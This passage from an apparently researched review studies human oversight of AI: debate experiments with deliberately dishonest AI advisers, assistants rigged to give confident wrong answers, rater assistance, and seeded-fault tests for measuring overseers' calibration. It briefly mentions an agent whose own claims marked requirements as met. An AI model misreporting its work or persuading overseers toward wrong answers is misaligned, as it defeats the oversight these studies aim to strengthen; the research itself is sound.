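These judges were right about three times in four, but their confident mistakes lowered their scores so much that they would have done better by saying they didn't know. Judges of human debates lost less. By the same calculation, they scored about −0.76, compared with −0.63 for someone who always said "84 percent".

These judges were still overconfident when they felt nearly certain, even though they saw the right answer after each session, competed on a leaderboard and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Michael and colleagues did not report whether accuracy or calibration improved over time, so the judges may have improved somewhat.

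### Language models as debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story questions with a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the one most likely to persuade. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after hearing one adviser, and 60 percent without any arguments.

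After debates, these judges were underconfident. When they read debates without taking part, their verdicts with at least 75 percent confidence covered 65 percent of the questions and were 94 percent accurate. However, the confidence scale stopped at 95 percent, so the judges could not express the near-certainty at which the earlier judges went most wrong.

Khan and colleagues also selected their judges carefully. They recruited 30 people, trained them and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. These judges had spent five weeks on trial versions before the main test, so long practice at judging debates doesn't always leave people overconfident. The experiment can't show whether practice improved their judgment, because the researchers withheld feedback during the main test to limit learning and changed the questions and models between trials.

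### Why one persuasive adviser can mislead

A judge who hears only one adviser can't tell whether there is no evidence against the adviser's answer or the adviser is hiding it. Michael and colleagues attributed 52 percent of the wrong verdicts in human single-adviser sessions to judges failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues found the same failure in 74 percent of such errors. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence, and the judge can also treat the lack of a good reply as evidence.

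The first of these experiments also shows why being persuaded is poor grounds for confidence. Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40 percent of the time. If half the advisers were honest, as the random assignment intended, an overall accuracy of 74 percent means that judges were right about 88 percent of the time with honest ones. The chance that a judge was right then depended on whether they sided with the adviser:

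- if they agreed: 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.40) ≈ 69 percent
- if they disagreed: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.12) ≈ 83 percent

Judges therefore had more reason for doubt when the adviser had convinced them. But someone who has just read a coherent case with genuine quotations and no objections probably wouldn't feel more doubtful.

When Khan and colleagues chose the most persuasive of many drafts, single advisers became relatively more convincing on wrong answers, and judges' accuracy fell. In debates, the same method helped the honest side more, and accuracy rose. They tested these effects mainly with AI judges, so the results are weaker evidence about people.

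Most real AI systems are right more often than these advisers, and a person who agrees with a reliable system will usually be right. But the same problem arises when the system is wrong, as with the display that marked requirements as met only because an agent said they were.

### Newer experiments with ordinary judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recorded people's confidence before and after they heard arguments and graded it with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while a single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. The most confident judges in the single-adviser condition were significantly overconfident.

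Carro, Mester and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 507 people, for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs about each topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers.

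In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With one adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The debate group's gain looks larger than it should because the group started below 50 percent. If everyone had merely guessed again after the debate, accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent. The final figure is consistent with 53 correct verdicts out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing. However, accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent in another condition, where people read debates before discussing them in groups. Debate therefore probably helped, though less than in the experiments with trained judges and marked quotations.

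Judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right, but it was too high. Across two of the conditions, judges were right 61.3 percent of the time. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time. Someone could use these ratings to choose which verdicts to recheck, but couldn't treat them as the probability that a verdict is right.

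### Experienced judges and rhetorical tricks

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges by experience, although not experience with AI. In the study, 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or constant returns to an early fact. The researchers gave the trick to the honest side in half of these debates and to the dishonest side in the other half. On average, the trick moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

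The judges' confidence was not a useful warning of errors. The 107 people who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to have sided with the trick, though this result was barely significant.

The judges rated their experience of judging and taking part in debates, and their familiarity with detective stories and with the trick they had seen. None of these made them more accurate or consistently protected them against the trick. Familiarity with the trick had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on whether judges sided with it. People very familiar with detective stories did worse than people with little familiarity (42 percent compared with 58), but with several such comparisons, one can easily reach this level of significance by chance.

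People with moderate experience of judging debates followed the trick more often than people with little or a lot, but this pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). It resembles the one Horowitz and Kahn found for AI background in the aircraft task.

Recognising a trick did not help either. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a trick agreed with that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else who read a manipulated debate. But their accuracy was about the same, at 52 percent compared with 51. The honest side used the trick as often as the dishonest side, so people who discounted it rejected good arguments as well as bad ones.

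The task was very hard, which limits how far these results apply to oversight in general. Even without tricks, judges were right only about 51 percent of the time, and accuracy ranged from 29 percent on one story to 72 percent on another. For the false suspect, the researchers chose the innocent character readers had most suspected, and they kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge. In such puzzles, a judge who feels sure of the culprit may well be wrong. Liu and colleagues did not report whether experienced judges were more confident, so their results can't show whether experience made anyone more overconfident.

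### Combining human and AI ratings

Google DeepMind has tested help for raters on a task closer to their everyday work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, and asked paid raters to judge whether each was accurate. The researchers also built an AI rater that searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

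The AI rater was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When people also saw the AI's search results and evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

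In this method, the AI's confidence decides who rates what, so people don't need to know their own limits, but the AI's confidence must be informative. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a later paper on combining people and AI, adds that the two must make different mistakes.

Jain and colleagues then tested which kinds of help make people rely on the AI too much. They gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and compared the groups' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences.

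| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than unaided |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

Evidence shown without reasoning or a verdict was the only assistance that helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The opposing outputs prevented over-reliance, but raters may have ignored them. The experiment used a single exchange, without the rebuttals that judges read in the other debate experiments.

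The full output contained all the evidence that helped the second group, but adding the AI's reasoning and verdict seems to have turned that evidence into a persuasive case for one answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The raters in the experiment did not always defer, since they disagreed with about one in seven of the AI's correct answers after seeing its full output.

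### Practice as a rater

Jain and colleagues later repeated parts of the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. This gain is much larger than the one Bowman and colleagues found, but some of it could have come from weaker raters leaving the pool.

The assistance that had helped raters before no longer did. On the doubtful sentences, evidence alone made no significant difference, and raters who saw the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence did worse than unaided ones. A simple reason is that better raters lose more accuracy by deferring to the AI. If the AI is right on 60 percent of sentences, a rater who would be right on 65 percent alone loses 5 percentage points by copying it, while one who would be right on 80 percent loses 20.

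Practised raters could therefore still be misled by wrong advice, as experienced radiologists were. The same amount of deference would do more damage after practice, so this doesn't show that practised raters deferred more often than new ones. The researchers also did not report how confident the raters were, so it is unclear whether the raters' self-assessment improved along with their accuracy.

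### The missing comparison

Experience of fact-checking, debating or solving mysteries is different from familiarity with AI. Judges who know how models work might be quicker to suspect that a fluent adviser is wrong, or they might overrate their ability to notice its mistakes. The results on debates, advisers and assisted rating don't favour either possibility.

The experiments that came closest to measuring self-judgment were too small to settle this. Researchers would need about 175 judges to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, the size found in the ChatGPT study. Bowman and colleagues analysed 8, Michael and colleagues had 19 and Khan and colleagues had 21. The two largest debate experiments had enough people, but each person judged only one debate. A single right or wrong verdict is very weak evidence of whether someone habitually overrates their judgment, so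 these experiments could also easily have missed an effect of this size.

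## Whether teaching, feedback and incentives reduce overconfidence

Rather than wait for overseers to learn from experience, organisations can teach them how AI fails, give them feedback, pay them for accuracy, or make them answer before they see the AI's answer. Researchers have tested all four, mostly on school pupils and paid online volunteers. Several improved people's decisions, but there is much less evidence that any helped people judge how good their decisions were.

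The experiments measured different outcomes: how often people were right, how often they followed wrong advice, how often they rejected right advice, and how well they judged their own performance. An intervention can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, someone who starts rejecting all of an AI's advice will no longer follow wrong advice (automation bias), but will also reject right advice (algorithm aversion).

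### A four-minute text and a two-hour workshop

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The shorter text introduced ChatGPT in general terms. The longer one, which pupils spent about four minutes reading, also explained how ChatGPT works, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips on using it. All the pupils then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

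| | Shorter text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.58 |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. The longer text seems to have made pupils reject more of ChatGPT's answers without making them better at choosing which to reject. Pupils who read the shorter text accepted right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 14 points for those who read the longer text.

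Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains this, because it should also have made pupils follow wrong advice less often. But with so few pupils, the effect on how often they followed wrong advice could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13, so the data are consistent with general aversion.

Suspicion also helped little in this task, because pupils could check an answer only by solving the puzzle. When they rejected a wrong answer, they had to choose from four others and chose correctly 22 times out of 69, which is not clearly better than guessing. Short texts don't always fail. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

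A longer lesson with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The workshop explained how language models work and fail. Pupils also practised a routine in small groups, in which they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer, and then revised the prompt or asked again.

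Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

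All the differences except the one for complete prompts were significant. The pupils still accepted most of the good prompts, so they had not simply become distrustful.

The study's main weakness is that Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the school timetable and did not know how good the pupils already were at science. They also had to drop 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. These problems could easily produce a one-point difference in the final score. They are less likely to explain the difference in follow-up questions, because it is so large.

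Before the test, pupils also filled in questionnaires about their views of ChatGPT, including whether they knew its limits, and about how they monitor their own thinking. Their answers predicted neither how they used the chatbot nor how well they did; the correlations with the final score were 0.01 and 0.04. This fits the weak link between self-rated and tested knowledge of AI in other studies. But the questionnaires had no question about how many problems pupils thought they had solved, so we can't tell from them whether the workshop made anyone less overconfident.

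The two studies differ too much to contradict each other. The Estonian pupils read that ChatGPT makes mistakes, while the French pupils practised dealing with them. In the tests, a French pupil who doubted an answer could ask the chatbot another question, but an Estonian pupil could only accept or reject a screenshot. Clerc and colleagues did not measure how often pupils followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Their results show that teaching can change how pupils check answers, but it remains unclear how many more errors they would catch as a result.

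We can't tell from the West Point cadets' education or the doctors' 20-hour course whether teaching reduces overconfidence, because nobody compared the people who were taught with similar people who were not.

Guidance while people work might help them judge their own performance more than a lesson beforehand. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared three groups in an undergraduate statistics course. Students who received guidance on using a language model judged their own performance most accurately. Those who could use one freely tended to be underconfident, and those without one tended to be overconfident. This result was exploratory and came from one small course.

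### Feedback on how people use AI

Maier and colleagues tested whether people use AI differently when they get feedback on how they use it. 704 adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Four of the five groups could ask an AI assistant for help during practice. The assistant gave hints by default and the full answer only on request.

After each problem, two of these groups read a short note about what they had asked the assistant for and how much of the method they had practised themselves. A language model wrote the notes, with instructions never to recommend using the assistant less.

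People who got the notes asked for the full answer on 11.5 percent of problems, compared with 16.5 percent for people who had an assistant but no notes. The notes mainly reduced repeated requests. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one too 56 percent of the time with the notes and 70 percent without them. People with the notes scored about 65 percent on the test, compared with 60 percent for those without them, though the plausible range for the difference runs from just below zero to 11 points. People who had practised without any AI scored 65 percent.

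Self-knowledge did not measurably improve. People predicted their scores before the test and rated their confidence in each answer during it. Neither the accuracy of the predictions nor the AUC differed significantly between the groups.

This is weak evidence. People in every group underestimated their scores, by between half a question and one question on average, so there was no general overconfidence to correct. The notes also described only how people had worked, because the researchers had forbidden comments on whether answers were right.

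The measure of sensitivity was also weak. Calculating an AUC requires at least one right and one wrong answer from each person, so the researchers had to leave out 303 of the 704 people. The rest gave only six answers each, which left few pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. The average AUC was 0.75 with the notes alone and 0.70 with the assistant but no notes or special rewards. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.14.

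The test also measured what people could do without AI. An overseer needs to know how well they judge an AI's work, but this experiment gave people little AI work to judge. The researchers had tuned the assistant until every number it gave in their trials was correct.

Feedback aimed at overconfidence would have to show people how sure they were alongside how often they were right. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes a display that does this during the work and after each batch of decisions. The researchers compared the display with two alternatives: asking people to imagine that their first answer was wrong, and having them treat their confidence as a bet. They warn that overall feedback alone can hide which cases make a person overconfident.

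Few researchers have tried to improve people's use of AI by correcting their self-confidence, according to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025). Some other attempts to reduce over-reliance have made people rely on AI too little.

### Pay combined with right-or-wrong feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer on others.

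In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The other group got neither the rewards nor the feedback. The first two rows of the table cover only puzzles on which people consulted the AI.

| | Neither | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
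| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on a puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Pay and feedback led people to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, but they still followed wrong advice more often than they rejected it. The longer text in Estonia, by contrast, mainly made pupils reject more right answers.

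Much of the improvement in the group given pay and feedback had little to do with how they treated the AI, because they also did 22 points better on the puzzle without it. When the AI was wrong, they did 19 points worse than without AI, compared with 12 points worse for the other group. After allowing for people trying harder, there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm done by wrong advice.

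Participants were about equally sure of their answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Pay and feedback did not reliably change their confidence. With AI available, average confidence was 82 percent. If it was about the same in both groups, overconfidence fell from roughly 32 points to 19, but only because accuracy rose from 50 to 63 percent. The programmers who saw their results between coding rounds showed the same pattern. People were still more often right when they felt surer.

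Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so they can't tell which one helped. Feedback is the more likely reason people became more selective, because it showed them that the assistant was often wrong. Pay alone didn't reduce overconfidence in the ChatGPT experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, where people promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates overestimated themselves as much as people promised nothing.

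### Rewards, penalties and "I don't know"

An overseer who can't tell whether an output is right should be willing to admit it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this willingness in 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

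The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6 and 3 percent.

The next three experiments added payments for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Only the first of the three measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100.

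| | Without AI | Without AI, money at stake | With AI | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 38 | 76 | 74 |

Without AI or financial incentives, people's average confidence almost exactly matched how often they were right. With AI, they were about two and a half times as confident but right about a third as often. Some must have given up answers they would have got right without it, rather than just using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

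In all three experiments, people with AI gave more right answers when money was at stake. They also consulted the AI less in the two experiments where they could choose whether to see its advice. They said "I don't know" more often in the two experiments that reminded them of the stakes before each question, with the rate rising from 2 to 8 percent in one and from 1 to 7 percent in the other. Averaged over the three experiments, the stakes restored about a third of the right answers that people had lost by having AI, but only about a sixth of the lost "I don't knows".

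The payment rule helps explain why it did not restore more. If a person's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

which is more than zero only if p is above 0.5. Someone who is 74 percent sure should therefore answer. By their own lights, many participants with AI were responding sensibly to the incentive, but their confidence was wrong. Rewards and penalties encourage people to act on what they believe about their accuracy, and they don't supply the missing information that the belief is false. In the experiment that first added the reminders, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions under this rule, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

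Marcoccia and colleagues built the questions to make the AI fail, so these figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in general. Newer models they tried often answered most of the questions correctly, though all of them failed on one. People who consult an AI that is usually right should say "I don't know" less often and be more confident, but the researchers did not study people using such an AI. Their results show how overconfident people become when they bring ordinary trust in AI to questions it can't answer, and overseers may not recognise when they are in that situation.

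In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it. Asking may still affect sensitivity. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, confidence tracked accuracy less well among people who had requested AI advice, but unrequested advice made no such difference. People who asked for advice may also have already been less sure which answers they knew.

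### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can't simply adopt it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) with 150 people in Spain who judged defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, while participants could choose high, medium or low. The system was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third.

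Half the participants judged each case before they saw the system's rating. On the third case, where the rating was wrong, 66 percent of them initially judged correctly, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the rating first. But when the first group then saw the rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43 percent gave the right verdict. In the other group, 34 percent did, and the difference between the groups at this step was not significant.

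Few participants actually adopted the wrong rating. The published counts imply the following verdicts with the rating on screen:

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 32 | 26 |
| "Medium" | 32 | 35 |
| The AI's wrong verdict | 10 | 15 |

So the wrong advice mostly made people unsure. This is a failure for a court that wants a verdict. An organisation, however, could treat a move from "low" to "medium" as a reason to get a second opinion, but only if it has recorded the first answer.

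Judging first also has a drawback if people don't then see the system's rating. When the system was right, 63 percent of those who had seen its rating judged both cases correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who had not yet seen it.

Whether the AI or the clinician gives an opinion first seems to matter less when the AI is more accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, diagnoses were right 85 percent of the time when the AI went first and 82 percent when the clinician did, but the difference was not significant. Clinicians with conventional resources were right 75 percent of the time. The AI alone scored 90 percent, so the trial provides little evidence on how well clinicians resist wrong advice.

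In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors rarely gave up a correct first answer after seeing the AI's. They included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for doctors without AI. But the AI alone scored 77.1 percent, so the doctors who used it may have kept many wrong answers. The trial did not test whether answering first made them keep their answers.

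Whether a first answer helps probably depends on how well people know when to stand by it. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that when a person's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time if they had been least confident and 36 percent if they had been most confident. Relying on confidence this way works well for people whose confidence tracks their accuracy, but it leads people who are confidently wrong to keep their wrong answers.

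### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these experiments measured people in the same session as the teaching, feedback or reward. The table shows what each measure changed.

| Measure | Decisions | Self-knowledge | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text on ChatGPT | More right advice rejected, no clear change in wrong advice followed | Confidence unchanged | At once |
| Workshop with practice | More checking, slightly higher scores | Not measured | After two days |
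| Notes on one's own AI use | Fewer full answers requested, probably better unaided scores | No clear change | Same session |
| Pay with right-or-wrong feedback | More wrong advice rejected, more right advice followed | Confidence no lower when the AI was wrong | Same session |
| Rewards and penalties | More right answers, slightly more "I don't knows" | Still extremely overconfident | Same session |
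| Answering first | Better first judgments, no clear change in final verdicts | Not measured | Same session |

The best evidence that feedback can help people judge their own accuracy comes from the Czech study of AI-written passages, where high confidence was a reliable sign of being right only among people who learned the right answers as they went along. That task had recurring signs that people could learn, so feedback may help less when overseers' cases have little in common. The debate judges saw the right answer after every session and were still overconfident when they felt nearly certain.

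None of these experiments tested whether people kept their better habits once the feedback or pay stopped, and overseers usually get little of either in ordinary work. The only long follow-up in this area found a harmful effect of teaching, with people who took a class in psychology and law still overclaiming two years later.

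## How to measure an overseer's calibration

To find out whether training or experience has made its overseers overconfident, an organisation has to compare how many faults they catch with how many they think they catch. Most organisations know neither number. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects compliance tests under the EU's AI Act to range from simple checklists to experiments that measure how well oversight works in a particular setting. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a reviewer took a course, but needs to know where the faults are to find out which ones the reviewer misses.

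### A test with seeded faults

The simplest way to know is to put them there. A seeded fault is an error that someone places on purpose in the material an overseer reviews. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose such tests for people who must take over when an automated checker fails. A test of calibration also has to record what overseers believe about their own work. It could go like this:

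1. Collect 200 real outputs from the AI system and have independent experts confirm that they are correct.
2. Plant a fault in 20 of them and shuffle the set.
3. Have the overseer review all 200 with their usual tools and deadlines. They accept or reject each output and give the probability, from 50 to 100 percent, that their verdict is right.
4. Before giving any feedback, ask how many of the outputs were faulty and what share of the faulty ones they caught.
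5. Compare these answers with the true numbers, and remove the planted faults before anyone uses the outputs.

The two questions in step 4 separate a mistaken belief about the AI from a mistaken belief about the overseer's own performance. An overseer may think the AI made five errors when it made 20, or know it made 20 and wrongly think they caught nearly all of them.

Step 3 uses percentages because researchers can compare them directly with accuracy. As Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition*, a confidence rating of 4 means little by itself.

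Measuring calibration also involves asking overseers for a decision, because people don't always act on their doubts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44 percent of the incorrect ratings and 10 percent of the correct ones. But they revised only 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17 percent where it was right.

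### What the results can hide

Suppose Carl approves all 200 outputs and is 90 percent sure each time. Dana rejects 21, of which 12 are faulty and 9 are fine. She is 60 percent sure of each rejection and 95 percent sure of each approval.

| | Carl | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Good outputs rejected | 0 of 180 | 9 of 180 |
| Right verdicts | 90% | 91.5% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 91.3% |
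| AUC | 0.50 | 0.73 |

An overseer can be perfectly calibrated on average and still catch no faults. The catch rate isn't enough by itself either, because an overseer who rejected every output would catch every fault. A test therefore has to report the catch rate, false alarms and sensitivity separately.

Average confidence can also hide a large error in an overseer's estimate of her catch rate. When most outputs are fine, slight overconfidence in approvals leads to a large overestimate. Dana's probabilities imply that she expects 12.6 of her 21 rejections to be right and about 9 of her 179 approvals to be wrong. That means she expects to have caught 12.6 of about 21.6 faults, or 58 percent, which is close to the true 60 percent. If she had been 98 percent sure of her approvals instead of 95, her average confidence would have been only 2.5 points above her accuracy, but she would have expected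 only 3.6 missed faults, which implies a catch rate of 78 percent.

### How much 20 faults can tell

Dana's 12 out of 20 is a rough measure of her true catch rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a 95 percent range of about 39 to 78 percent. If she estimated that she had caught 80 percent of the faults, she was probably overconfident, by somewhere between 2 and 41 points. If she estimated 75 percent, she might have been right about her usual performance and unlucky that day.

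Comparing individuals is harder still. If ten overseers all have a true catch rate of 60 percent, chance alone would typically give the top scorer about 77 percent and the bottom scorer about 43 percent. A manager who promoted the top scorer and retrained the bottom scorer would be acting on chance differences. The manager would need to test two overseers on nearly 100 faults each to have an 80 percent chance of telling one who catches 60 percent of faults from one who catches 40 percent.

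Groups are much easier to measure than individuals. The firm hired by Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session, which reveals almost nothing about an individual, but with 1,053 testers it was enough to estimate the group's refusal rate to within about 2 percentage points. For a group, it also helps to plant different faults for different people. If everyone sees the same 20 faults and three of those faults happen to be very hard, the group will look worse than it is.

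### The Brier score

One of the debate experiments used the Brier score, a common single-number measure of the quality of someone's probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which here is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 0.01 |
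| 60% | Right | 0.16 |
| 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |
| 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |

The average of these four scores is 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 a person would get by saying "50 percent" every time. The average is this high mainly because of the one confident mistake.

The score rewards honesty because of the squaring. Suppose an overseer believes that a verdict has probability p of being right but reports q. The score they should expect is

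p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If an overseer thinks a judgment has probability p of being right but reports q, their expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). They can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so they do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who is 70 percent sure expects a squared error of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim to be certain. If the score were the unsquared gap between report and outcome, the same person would do better by exaggerating, with an expected gap of 0.42 for saying "70 percent" and 0.30 for saying "100 percent".

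Carl's Brier score is 0.090 and Dana's is 0.064. Fleming and Lau describe a way to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance depends only on how often the person is right. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. Carl has an outcome variance of 0.090, and his calibration error and resolution are both 0. Dana has an outcome variance of about 0.078, a calibration error of 0 and a resolution of about 0.014. Her advantage comes from being right slightly more often and from being less confident in the verdicts that were more likely to be wrong.

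The first part also makes Brier scores misleading when tests differ in difficulty. If only 2 of the 200 outputs were faulty and Carl approved them all with 99 percent confidence, his score would fall to about 0.01, far better than Dana's, even though he missed both faulty outputs.

### Separating self-knowledge from skill

An overseer who is better at finding faults will usually also have a higher AUC, even if they know themselves no better. The reason comes from signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues also use to describe monitoring. In this theory, each output gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is, and they reject it when the impression passes a threshold. Faulty outputs tend to look more suspicious, and d′ measures by how much:

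d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Dana caught 60 percent and wrongly rejected 5 percent, so her d′ is 0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.9. Carl's would be 0.

An overseer with perfect insight would be least sure of outputs close to the threshold, because those are the hardest to call. Two such overseers can still have different AUCs if their d′ differs. If neither leans towards accepting or rejecting, one with a d′ of 1 would have an AUC of about 0.66 and one with a d′ of 2 would have an AUC of about 0.80.

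Meta-d′, which McIntosh and colleagues used in their study of visual puzzles, corrects for such differences in skill. It is the d′ that would produce a person's confidence ratings if they had perfect insight, and dividing it by their actual d′ gives their efficiency. If Dana's meta-d′ were 1.33, her efficiency would be 0.7, meaning that her confidence reflected 70 percent of the evidence behind her verdicts. A weaker overseer whose d′ and meta-d′ were both 1 would have an efficiency of 1, despite being less able than Dana to say which verdicts to recheck. The AUC is therefore the better measure for an organisation choosing verdicts for a second review, while efficiency suits researchers who want to know whether familiarity damages self-knowledge.

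The measure needs a lot of data. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large existing datasets. Meta-d′ rose steeply when the task got easier, while the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ changed only slightly. With 50 trials per person, two halves of the same person's data agreed poorly on every measure, and Rahnev recommends at least 100. Even with 400 trials, a person's ratio on one day poorly predicted their ratio on another (reliability 0.42, where 1 is perfect). *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found poor reliability from one test to the next. The ratio is therefore better suited to comparing large groups than to certifying individuals.

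These studies used simple two-choice tasks, mostly with many right and many wrong answers. Dana made only 17 mistakes in 200 verdicts, too few to estimate meta-d′ reliably. A test designed for this purpose would need faults in more of the outputs, perhaps half, and the faults should be about equally hard to find.

When overseers work with an AI checker, their catch rate reflects both the people and the checker. Gan and Gan suggest testing the people alone, the checker alone and the two together. If the people and the checker have independent evidence and the people use it fully, the square of their combined d′ equals the sum of the squares of their separate d′ values. People with a d′ of 1.6 and a checker with 2.5 should therefore reach about 3.0 together. If they fall short, their evidence overlaps or the people are using the checker badly, for example by deferring to it when they should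 trust their own judgment.

### Regression to the mean

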